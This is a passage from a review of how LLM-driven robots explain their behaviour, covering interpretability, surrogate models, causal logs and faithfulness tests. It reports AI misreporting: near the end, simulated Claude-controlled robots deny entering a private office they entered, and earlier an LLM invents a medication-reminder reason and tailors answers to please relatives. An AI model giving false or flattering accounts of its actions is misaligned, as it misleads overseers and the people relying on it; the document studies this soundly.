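Hunt and colleagues describe systems in which software names the objects and features around the robot, an LLM chooses among the objects, and other models control the robot's movement. Anything the software leaves out of its description cannot influence the LLM's choice. Zhang and Soh encountered this problem in an interactive video survey of 65 people, in which a robot arm passed kitchen utensils. The robot always dropped the knife, so its planner used DaVinci's predictions of people's trust to keep them from relying on the robot too much. Five people chose to fetch the egg whisk themselves. The robot then offered them the knife because it predicted that they wouldn't trust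 it with that either, but all five let it go ahead. They explained afterwards that the knife's handle was shaped like the spatula's, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder to grip. The LLM's prompts hadn't covered shape. If the robot had said that it offered the knife because it expected a refusal, that explanation would have described its plan accurately, even though the prediction was wrong.

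A description can also contain an error, which a faithful explanation will repeat, as when the robot counted coats as guests. Many newer models take in camera images directly, so they don't need a written description. This removes one source of error, but it also removes text that an engineer could have checked against the room.

The plan that an LLM writes may differ from what the robot does. Hunt and colleagues mention systems in which engineers leave the LLM unchanged and train smaller models around it to adapt its plans to what the robot can do. An explanation taken from the LLM's plan could then describe actions the robot did not take.

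A robot's maker may also depend on another company for its language model. Zhang and Soh ran T5 on their own workstation but could reach DaVinci only through OpenAI's servers. They couldn't get the training data for either model, so they couldn't rule out that it included the public datasets behind their tests. OpenAI withdrew DaVinci in January 2024, so a robot maker that had relied on it could no longer rerun an old decision to find out what had caused it. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes similarly complain that models trained on internet-scale data leave robot designers with less control over the training and internal workings.

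Some roboticists accept the opacity and try to contain it. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2024), in *Scarecrows in Oz*, propose using LLMs as "Scarecrows", brainless black-box modules that fill in for parts of a robot that researchers haven't properly built yet. The comparison is with Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of the missing software. They expect that researchers will eventually have to replace or supplement at least some of these modules with ones that have a better theoretical basis. A robot built this way could honestly report what went into the module and what came out, and admit that it has no account of the middle. This works well if the module only words a greeting. If the module decides whether to vacuum, the middle is what the guest was asking about. (An experimenter can at least interview the hidden person afterwards.)

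Doğan, Markelius and Gunes identify three challenges for explanations from robots that adapt to their users. First, the training data carries biases and habits that may not suit the user. Second, current systems tend to give everyone the same explanation. Third, researchers don't yet know how to tailor explanations to different people while staying faithful to the model and open about what the robot is adapting and why. Designers of older robots had an easier task because they had usually collected the data in small studies and knew who the participants were.

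Biased training data and hidden adaptation are problems of opacity. Suppose a robot in a care home begins to keep its distance from one resident. The cause might be something the resident did last week or a pattern in internet text written before the robot was built, and the robot's maker may have no way to tell which. Generic explanations aren't really a problem of opacity, because a robot with a symbolic planner could also give everyone the same explanation.

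### People misreport their reasons too

One reply is that people are no better at reporting their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes it, so an observer's guess can be as good as the person's own account. Doubters make a very similar argument about LLMs.

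The comparison is partly fair, because we work with colleagues who can't introspect perfectly and it would be odd to demand more of a vacuum cleaner. But Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people's reports tend to be right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. If the same holds for LLMs, the robot's explanation is most likely to be right when there really is a party going on, and most likely to be wrong when the cause was a pile of coats or the layout of a prompt. Engineers need an explanation much more in the second situation than in the first.

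People's explanations are also useful because they constrain what the speaker does later, which has little to do with introspection. Someone who tells a friend "I don't vacuum while people are talking" has made a sort of promise, and will be embarrassed if the friend catches them doing it next week. An LLM's answer does not constrain its next decision in this way unless engineers store the answer and feed it back in.

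Robots are much easier to experiment on than people. An engineer with a fixed copy of a model can run the same scene a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas a researcher can't wipe a shopper's memory and repeat the choice with the stockings moved. A doubtful explanation can still suggest which detail to change. Zhang and Soh learned that handles might matter by asking people for their reasons, and those reasons would be worth testing even if some of them were wrong.

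### Reading the network instead of asking it

If an LLM's own account of its reasons is unreliable, engineers might be able to read the reasons from the network instead. This looked very hard in 2023, when Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a trained network performs but don't understand why it results in the behaviour they see.

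A large part of that arithmetic takes place in units called neurons. For an input *x*, the output of a layer of neurons is

*a*₁(*x*)·*w*₁ + *a*₂(*x*)·*w*₂ + … + *a*ₘ(*x*)·*w*ₘ,

where *a*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly neuron *i* responds to the input and *w*ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes. Researchers can study what makes *a*ᵢ large, and which words *w*ᵢ makes more likely. For years they thought that this wouldn't get them far, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

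In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many apparently unrelated responses grew out of each other. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds and on what counts as one thing, and offers it as a rough guide.

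In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model then used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, and it would be harder to tell a passage about guests from one about flatmates. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

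Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the name "John" for both the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but on different occasions, and its contribution is the same each time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent related concepts.

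This progress weakens the claim that the steps inside an LLM are unreadable in principle, but it doesn't yet produce the reason for a decision. Knowing what each neuron does is a bit like having a dictionary for a very long book. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses with little harm to the model's predictions, but that still left 320 neurons active in each layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

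*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes two harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the workings of top models is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are more compatible than they look, because one can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they combine to produce a particular answer.

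Replacing a model's own explanation with one read off its network may only replace one plausible story with another. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and, because of faulty statistics, found "brain activity" that appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI. Several popular methods for explaining networks produce plausible explanations even when the networks are filled with random numbers and have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every such explanation against explicit alternatives. A robot maker who reads "guests present" off a network should therefore check that changing that part of the network changes what the robot does.

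### Looking inside models that move robots

Researchers have begun to make this check on vision-language-action models, which can hardly give reasons because they output only movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose contributions favoured words such as "fast" and "slow". They found that training on robot movements had switched fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions, and that many of the others still represented recognisable concepts.

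They then set the strength of chosen neurons, *a*ᵢ in the formula above, to a fixed value. In simulated household tasks, turning up the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 27.73% further on average than turning up the "slow" ones. They also steered a real arm as it put a toy penguin in a basket and a toy seal on a plate. So the concept "slow" in this model affects how slowly the arm moves, and a faithful explanation needs this kind of evidence. Even so, Häon and colleagues consider the available methods for interpreting these models far short of classical robotics' explicit models of motion and control.

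*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) estimates the robot's state and actions from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, and steers them without retraining, in simulation and on hardware. The accuracy of the estimates varies with the model, the dataset and the feature. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes a study by Swann and colleagues that separates internal features for general-purpose movements from features that reflect a memorised training episode. This distinction could matter a good deal for explanations. If a robot reached to the left because the scene resembled one of its training demonstrations, that resemblance is the true reason, but a person would not think of giving it.

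*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) shows why an explanation of a robot's action must cover more than what the robot recognised. Its probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could recover the link between the instruction and the scene more than 99% of the time. The fault was in a later part of the network, which produces the action. A robot that knocks over a cup may have identified the cup correctly, in which case the explanation "I didn't see it" would be wrong.

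For now, these methods are for engineers with access to the model's internals. They can show that a concept is active and sometimes that it changes the robot's movement. A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons in open models to help an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. A robot maker with an open model could try something similar after an accident, but one that rents a closed model would have to ask the supplier to do it.

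Suppliers already do this kind of work on their own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models and towards more immediate safety work, including investigations of why a model misbehaved. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so a robot's reasoning text may include less and less of what led to its decision.

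None of this gives the guest in the hallway an immediate answer. Even if an engineer could find the few hundred neurons that lowered the score, somebody would have to translate them into a sentence about guests or noise. At Goodfire, AI agents write the descriptions of the neurons, so a robot that used them would again rely on a language model's words, though this time an engineer could test those words against the neurons.

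## Methods that build explanations around a language model

If engineers can't rely on an LLM to report its own reasons, they can take the reasons from something they can read, such as a log, a set of rules or a simpler model, and give the LLM the easier job of turning them into a sentence. The robot with the hand-written rule about guests already works this way. Researchers have extended the idea to whole tasks and robots, and even to black boxes. The explanation depends heavily on what the LLM is given, which may be a record of the program's own conditions or just a photograph of the room.

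### Rewording a log

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a system for robots in retirement homes. The robot runs on a behaviour tree, a chart in which its programmers set out in advance the steps of each task and the conditions for moving between them. Each time the robot changes what it is doing, the software adds a row to a causal log, recording the change and the conditions behind it. If the robot offers the lunch menu to a resident called Jose, the row shows that it had detected him, he hadn't ordered yet and it wasn't time for therapy.

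When somebody asks why the robot did something, the system works through four steps.

1. A classifier works out which event the question is about, and whether the person asking is a resident, a relative or a technician.
2. The software finds the latest row for that event.
3. It replaces the codes in the row with descriptions from a hand-written dictionary and joins them with "because" and "and".
4. A small LLM, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, condenses the result for the person who asked.

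Up to the third step, the explanation is true of the robot's program. The robot offered the menu because those conditions held, and anyone with the code can check this. The system gives only the direct causes, but each row in the log points to the earlier rows that produced its conditions, so the software could trace the causes back as far as the camera's detections. The log leaves the cause of a detection empty because it depends on the world outside the program.

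The LLM can introduce mistakes in the fourth step. In one test, its input was a sentence reporting that the robot had ended Alberto's therapy session and a clumsily worded dictionary entry meaning that he either had no therapy scheduled or had just completed it. One rewording, for his family, was that the robot had finished his session. Another was that he hadn't had a session scheduled that day.

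The LLM reworded each answer in four ways, using the log sentence alone, the sentence and the question, the sentence and the person's role, or all three. Thirty people, most of them staff of a university electronics department, chose the best version for an imagined resident, relative or technician. The version based on all three won 72% of the votes overall and a majority on each of the 12 questions.

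One question was why the robot had started moving around the room of somebody's father. According to the log sentence, the robot had finished a request, notified the therapist and was moving to random places in search of something to do. An answer that stayed close to this sentence got 3% of the votes. The most popular answer, with 87%, was that the robot was looking for other ways to help, "perhaps by reminding him of his medication schedule", which the LLM had made up. A relative who hears this might stop checking whether the father has taken his tablets.

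### Comparing one run with another

A row in a log can explain a single action, but people may also want to know why a job took longer than usual. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations from which a program can draw inferences. In the study, a robot arm helped a person inspect trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives, and left a case to the person whenever it was uncertain of its verdict. For each of 18 runs, the software recorded how long the run took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was uncertain.

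Rules then label one run as faster, shorter or cheaper than another, and each run as typical or atypical. To find out what is typical, the software sorts the 18 values of a property, *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ … ≤ *x*₁₈, and looks for the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of them. Since 0.68 × 18 = 12.24, the interval has to hold 13 values, so the software picks the *i* that gives the smallest

*x*ᵢ₊₁₂ − *x*ᵢ.

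A run counts as typical only if all three of its properties fall inside their intervals. A run that took an ordinary amount of time is still atypical if the robot had doubts unusually often.

Every statement in the resulting text follows from the data and the rules, but hardly anyone would want to listen to it. The most detailed comparisons of two runs averaged 1,789 words, about 12 minutes of speech. An LLM told to shorten the text, simplify the language and keep the meaning cut the average to 132 words, which takes less than a minute to say. A further request for brevity roughly halved that length. The LLM failed badly once, turning a very long comparison into 941 words of bullet points that scored much worse for readability than the original. Each explanation also took 10 to 20 seconds to produce, which is slow for a conversation.

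To check that the meaning had survived, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two texts,

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* and *v* list how often each word occurs in each text, leaving out very common words. A score of 1 is the maximum, and the averages for the three levels of detail ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. But the measure ignores word order. "The first run was faster than the second" and "The second run was faster than the first" would score a perfect 1, although one of them must be false. So the scores show that the LLM kept much of the vocabulary, and somebody would still have to compare the statements with the database to find out whether it kept the facts. The researchers also haven't yet tried the explanations on users.

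The explanations leave out the part of this robot that is hardest to understand, which is how its neural network judged whether each case was damaged. The ontology can record that the network's confidence fell below its threshold three times, which slowed the run, but not what was unusual about those three cases.

### Choosing between several explainers

A household robot usually runs on several programs, and each can fail in its own way. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) gave a TIAGo home robot a separate explainer for each of its five parts.

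| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | An LLM reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | An LLM reads the navigation software's log |
| Asking people for help | A causal model works out what change would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed message reports that a sentence ran too long |
| Pizza recommender | LIME, a widely used tool, ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

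The causal model produces statements of the form "Y happened because X was *x*; if X had been *x*\*, Y\* would have happened", which an LLM then rephrases in more natural language. For example, the robot can explain that it failed to get help because the only person around was too far away, and that it would have asked someone closer.

When someone asks a question, a selector first checks the robot's most recent plan. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector picks the explainer for that part. Otherwise, an LLM picks the explainer that best fits the question. As a result, if the robot has just got stuck in the hall, someone who asks why it chose a margherita may hear about the obstacle instead.

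Love and colleagues staged 20 situations in a studio apartment, such as a blocked route or a person who refused to help. With three versions of the instruction and three wordings of the question, this gave 180 explanations. Three of the researchers, who did not know which system had produced each explanation, judged whether it named the real cause and contained nothing false. HEXAR's explanations met both criteria in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for a single LLM that received all the same logs and settings. Giving an LLM the facts therefore does not ensure that it finds the relevant ones.

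Combining all five explainers did little better, at 67%. The combined answers named the real cause 92% of the time, but 32% of them also contained something false. The planner's explainer caused most of these errors because it tended to find faults in plans that were fine. In one test, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason, while the combined answer added that the robot had planned its route wrongly. HEXAR took 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the combined version, because it ran only one explainer.

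Love and colleagues created most of the faults by changing settings, placing obstacles or inserting bad plans, and each situation had one correct answer. A robot with both a jammed brush and a room full of guests would be a harder test, because the selector picks just one explainer. The causal model describes conditions in the robot's own program, whereas the planner's explainer describes a plan after the event. The planner's explainer can therefore show that the plan left out fetching the coffee from the kitchen, but not why the planner omitted that step.

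### Imitating a black box

When an LLM or another neural network makes the decision, there may be no readable conditions to look up. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, instead fit a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable imitation of the original. Their surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an action.

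They run the black box and fit a tree to its choices. Then they let the tree act as well, add the situations it gets into to the data and fit it again, so that it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Out of the set Π of possible trees, they want the one with the lowest expected loss,

π̂ = argmin E[*L*(*s*, *a*, π)] over π in Π,

where *s* is a situation, *a* is what the black box did in it, and *L* measures how badly the tree π reproduces that choice. To explain an action, they follow the tree's questions from top to bottom for the current situation and have an LLM put this path into words.

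Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in simple grid worlds. In one, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the engineer walks past visible rubble and the path through the tree depends only on which rooms are unexplored, the LLM can infer that the engineer is exploring first and will clear the rubble later. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents would go straight for the rubble and the victims. In 20 ambiguous situations where the agents were exploring, it identified their strategy 90% of the time with the path and never without it, even when it had examples of their past behaviour. An LLM that explains a robot's behaviour at a party may make the same mistake.

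The tree-based explanations also helped people. In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting an agent's next move were about four times as high with a tree-based explanation as with none, and not significantly different from the odds with a human expert's explanation. They were about 14 times as high as with an explanation based on examples of past behaviour, which suggests that the example-based explanations made predictions worse than no explanation did. Yet participants liked them about as much as the tree-based ones. Some said afterwards that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but could have been right for a different agent. Participants also couldn't tell which explanations contained invented facts.

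*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that also took follow-up questions. When a user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in another room, the LLM answered that the medic either hadn't observed the victim or hadn't taken the victim into account, which could be a flaw. Only five people tried this, and they found it useful mainly when the agent was behaving badly.

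These explanations are true of the black box only to the extent that the tree bases its decisions on the same reasons, and the data can easily fail to show whether it does. Suppose a household robot's LLM lowers its score for vacuuming because music is playing, and the owner always plays music when there are guests. A tree that checks whether more than two people are present will reproduce every recorded decision and give the wrong reason for each. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing scenes with music and no guests, but only if they think of music as a possible cause. The method also needs a list of features to check, so in its present form it can't work directly from camera images.

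Zhang and colleagues accept that an explanation may not match the real decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough ideas we have about why other people or pets do things. That standard seems fair for someone deciding whether to step out of a robot's way, but too low for an engineer looking for the fault after an accident.

### Describing what the robot sees

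Some systems base their explanations on camera images. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) built one for a small mobile robot designed to avoid interrupting people. The robot takes a photograph, and a vision-language model writes a caption for it. Software then makes a heatmap of the most important regions of the photograph, and GPT-3.5 Turbo combines the caption and a summary of the heatmap into one sentence.

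The prompt requires GPT-3.5 to begin with "I see" and to end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The first half of the resulting sentence is true of the photograph if the caption is correct. The second half isn't based on what the robot is doing, because the prompt contains nothing about the route that the navigation software has picked, so the robot may announce that it is going round to the left while it turns right. The heatmap comes from a separate image-recognition network, so it shows which regions influenced that network's output, not which ones made the robot turn.

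Of the 30 people who watched the robot, 73% agreed that its explanations had helped them understand its decisions, although the LLM had no information about those decisions. An explanation took about 20 seconds on average, on very modest hardware, while a whole test run lasted only 22 to 25 seconds. Sotomi and colleagues treat this delay as the main problem still to solve, but the LLM's lack of information about the robot's route matters more. Adding the chosen turn to the prompt should fix that more easily.

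### Fitting the explanation to the listener

All these systems have to decide how much to tell each person. A robot could do this by estimating what each person already believes about it and explaining only where those beliefs differ from how it works. Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, in *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, apply this idea to a robot that patrols a hospital's geriatric unit and alerts the nurses if, for example, a patient has fallen or a vulnerable person is standing up alone.

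One LLM summarises the robot's log for the last five minutes. Another identifies the topic of the person's question, and the software retrieves the rules the developers wrote for that topic, such as when the robot should raise an alarm. A third reads the person's earlier questions and use of the nurses' app, and summarises what they probably know. A fourth uses all of this to write the answer.

Gebellí and colleagues tried the system on two months of real logs with three simulated users. Someone who had hardly used the robot got a detailed answer about a missed alarm. A regular user who repeated a question after a week got a short one. A user who had been on holiday for over a month got a long answer again, with a reminder of earlier conversations. This is sensible behaviour, but no nurse has yet judged the answers. The profile could easily be wrong, since a nurse may have dismissed the same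 alarm many times without ever learning what sets it off. And with a five-minute window, the robot can't draw on its log to answer a question about the start of the shift. (Gebellí and colleagues plan to remove this limit.)

The retirement-home system tailors its answers more coarsely, by guessing the person's role from the wording of the question. When 30 people wrote questions in each of the three roles, it guessed correctly 84% of the time by one count in the article and 79% by another. Its designers note that some visitors may not want the robot to identify them as family, and suggest electronic badges to keep personal information from outsiders. That precaution seems necessary, because anyone who says "my father" can hear about a resident's therapy.

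Tailoring can also make an explanation less faithful. The retirement-home researchers published 12 answers to why the robot was moving around. Four of the six answers written when the LLM was told the person's role mentioned medication, compared with none of the six written without it. This is a small sample from one small model, but the likely reason is that an LLM told it is talking to a worried relative can better predict what the relative would like to hear.

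Doğan, Markelius and Gunes warn that a robot that adapts too closely to someone can gain emotional influence over that person and subtly manipulate them. They also doubt that training a model for each individual is practical, for instance when a school robot moves between many classrooms. They would start with explanations suited to a group, such as children of a certain age or people with similar access needs, and refine them as feedback comes in. They would prefer to do this with small, carefully chosen datasets, put together with the people concerned, rather than with ever larger collections from the internet.

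### GRACE and the reasons people give

GRACE uses people's reasons for judging whether a robot's actions are appropriate. Doğan and colleagues built it on MannersDB+, a collection of 3,000 simulated home scenes, 1,000 for each of three robots. People scored how appropriate nine actions would be in each scene, including vacuuming, carrying warm food and starting a conversation, and explained their scores in their own words.

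A network can't easily learn from free text, so one of the researchers read 100 of these explanations and identified nine recurring themes. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the rest, and its labels matched hand labels 95% of the time in a check of 200 samples. The researchers dropped two themes, noise and the direction people were facing, because too few explanations mentioned them. That left seven categories: whether people were busy, whether the action was safe, which way the robot faced, how much room it had, whether it could do the task, how close it was to people, and how crowded the scene was. Each category takes the value 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 meaning the explanation was neutral.

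GRACE first determines whether people would agree about a scene. For scenes that people have already scored, the software computes the variance of their scores for each of the nine actions. A clustering algorithm then divides the scenes into a "certain" group, where the variances are low, and an "uncertain" group. A new scene has no scores, so a classifier predicts its group from its description.

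The best classifier for this step did barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 56% compared with 50% for guessing. People who tried the same task got 45%. Doğan and colleagues think more ratings would help, since only about three people had scored each scene. In an older dataset with about 15 ratings per scene, the best classifier reached 64%. With the current classifier, the robot would often rely on the LLM alone when people disagree, or ask for reasons it doesn't need.

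For uncertain scenes, GRACE corrects the LLM's score with an autoencoder, a neural network that converts its input into an internal code and reconstructs data from that code. An extra input, the condition, selects which of two tasks the network performs.

| Job | Scores going in | Reasons going in | What the network should output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the LLM | The LLM's nine scores | People's reasons | People's scores and reasons |
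| Generate reasons | People's nine scores | 0.5 in every category | People's scores and reasons |

Training minimises a loss that combines the errors in both outputs,

*L* = 0.6 · MSE(*S*, *S*′) + 0.4 · BCE(*E*, *E*′),

where *S* and *E* are people's scores and reasons, and *S*′ and *E*′ are the network's versions. MSE is the average squared difference between the scores. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is the average over the seven categories of

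−[*E* ln *E*′ + (1 − *E*) ln(1 − *E*′)],

which punishes confident mistakes most. If the right value for a category is 1, an output of 0.8 costs 0.22 and an output of 0.2 costs 1.61.

GRACE did the first job fairly well. GPT-4o's own scores had a root-mean-square error of 1.37 points on the five-point scale and a correlation of 0.34 with people's scores. GRACE reduced the error to 1.10 and raised the correlation to 0.52. But not all of this improvement came from the reasons. In the scenes with usable reasons, an autoencoder that corrected GPT-4o's scores without seeing any reasons had an error of 1.21, against 1.09 for GRACE. An ordinary neural network that predicted people's scores directly from the scene descriptions, without an LLM, also had an error of 1.21 on the full data. Learning from people's scores seems to have accounted for at least as much of the gain as learning from their reasons.

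The choice of LLM made almost no difference to the final result. On its own, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did much worse than GPT-4o, with an error of 1.59, but after GRACE corrected them, both had an error of 1.09. The reasons came from the same people whose scores GRACE had to predict, so in a home, somebody would have to give the robot a reason before it could improve its predicted score.

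These results are for 2024 models, and newer models have been tested differently. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 100 people choose what a companion robot should do in written scenes from home life, such as comforting someone or staying quietly nearby. GPT-5.6-sol answered as 16 different personalities, and a vote among them decided its choice. It matched a person's first choice 41% of the time and picked an action the person had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% and 37.3% for random choices. The most popular action in each scene accounted for only 49% of people's choices, so a system that gives everyone the same answer could not match more than 49%. This supports the idea behind GRACE, that a robot should find out what the people in front of it want and why.

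GRACE's second function is the one that resembles explanation. In one example, people gave vacuuming and mopping a 1 and starting a conversation a 5. From these and the other scores, the network inferred that the robot was close to people (probability 0.73), the scene was crowded (0.72) and the robot was facing people (0.68). This is impressive because the network receives no description of the scene. But Doğan and colleagues show only three such examples and don't report how often the generated reasons are right.

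More importantly, these are reasons for scores that people gave. The network doesn't use the LLM's scores for this task, so its output can't reveal why the LLM scored vacuuming as it did. An engineer could replace people's scores with the LLM's, but the network would then produce the reasons people usually give for such scores, and these would be plausible whether or not they were faithful.

### Three answers to the same question

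Suppose the owner has told the robot to vacuum while five people are in the living room. The robot's program checks the battery and then asks an LLM to score vacuuming. The score is 1.4, below the 3.5 the program requires, so the robot stays on its charger. A guest asks why. None of these systems has run on such a robot, but we can work out roughly what three of them would answer.

With a causal log, the robot would answer, "I am staying here because vacuuming scored 1.4 and I need 3.5 to start." This is entirely faithful to the program but not much use to the guest, because the log records only the score and not the reason for it.

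To use a fitted tree, engineers would first run the LLM on thousands of scene descriptions and fit the tree to its decisions. If the tree's first split were on the number of people, the robot would say, "I don't vacuum when there are more than two people in the room." The guest could use this to predict that the robot will start once most people have left.

GRACE's designers tested it only on a dataset, not on a physical robot. It would need somebody to score the nine actions. If the guest gave vacuuming a 1 and conversation a 5, the robot might say, "The room is crowded and I am close to people." It couldn't say that the vacuum is loud, which is probably the guest's main objection, because noise is one of the two themes the researchers dropped.

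The answers come apart when the real cause changes.

| Why the robot really stayed put | Causal log | Fitted tree | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM reacted to the guests | Low score | More than two people | Crowded room |
| The LLM reacted to music that always comes with guests | Low score | More than two people | Crowded room |
| The battery was flat | Flat battery | More than two people | Crowded room |

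Only the causal log shows the flat battery, because the program itself checks the battery. The tree might show it too if engineers included the battery level and fitted the tree to the robot's actions instead of the LLM's scores. None of the three can separate the effect of the guests from that of the music. To do that, someone has to run the LLM on a scene with music playing in an empty room.

A robot maker could combine the first two answers: "Vacuuming scored too low for me to start, and in tests it usually scores low when more than two people are in the room." The first half comes from a record, but the second is an estimate. If an LLM shortens this to "I'm waiting because you have company", the explanation is much more pleasant to hear but loses the only sign that part of it is an estimate.

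## Whether language models describe robot behaviour truthfully

An engineer could test whether a robot's explanation, "I'm waiting because you have company", is true by rerunning the evening without the guests, provided the engineer also rules out a second cause, such as a flat battery. Researchers have run many similar experiments, mostly on simulated robots. The results vary a lot with the model and with what the explanation is about.

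### Ways to test an explanation

A test that changes one factor at a time has to track both the robot's action and its explanation. Suppose a robot says it isn't vacuuming because guests are present, but music actually lowered its score for vacuuming. The robot starts vacuuming when an engineer turns off the music, so its explanation left out a real cause. It still doesn't vacuum when the guests leave and the music keeps playing, so its explanation also named a cause that made no difference. The test also has to include unlikely causes, because otherwise a model that always gives the most plausible reason will pass.

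Researchers can plant a hint in the prompt to avoid having to guess which factors influenced a model's score. They add something that ought to be irrelevant, such as a note that the previous robot in this house gave vacuuming a 5, and check whether the new score moves towards 5. If it does, they know for certain that the note was one cause and can count how often the model's explanations mention it. An explanation that leaves out the note is then unfaithful, but one that mentions it may still omit other causes, so the test can't show that an explanation is faithful.

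The simplest check is to compare the explanation with the event log. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) mentions the Embodied First Exam, a set of simulated robot tasks that verifies outcomes independently of the agent's reports. A log of movements shows what the robot did and usually not why, but a model that gets the actions wrong can hardly be right about the reasons for them.

When a model writes reasoning text before it acts, researchers can also edit the text and see whether the action follows. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn this idea into a definition. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a manoeuvre (*z*₃) before it chooses a path. In a strictly faithful model, information would travel along a single chain,

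*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*,

where *o* is what the car observes and *a* is the path. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and there must be no side route by which the camera image can bring back the original plan.

Testing this by intervention is generally too impractical to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues also use a weaker measure,

*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) · *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) · *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) · *R*(*z*₃, *a*) · *R*(*z*₂, *a*),

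where each *R* is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if they aren't. One broken link makes the whole product 0. Given a perfect judge of consistency, a strictly faithful model always scores 1. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model could choose its path straight from the image and write a story that happens to match.

### The robot that denied entering an office

The most direct evidence that an LLM will misreport what its robot did comes from tests of Anthropic's own models. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but in the simulator they often failed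 to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

A robot can make a false statement because it misperceived something or because its answer doesn't match what its language model had computed.

| Where the robot went | What the model had concluded | Its answer | What went wrong |
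|---|---|---|---|
| Into the office | It stayed in the corridor | "I didn't go in" | Misperception |
| Into the office | It may have gone in | "I didn't go in" | Undisclosed doubt |
| Into the office | It went in | "I didn't go in" | False report |
| Along the corridor | It went in | "I didn't go in" | False report that happens to be true |

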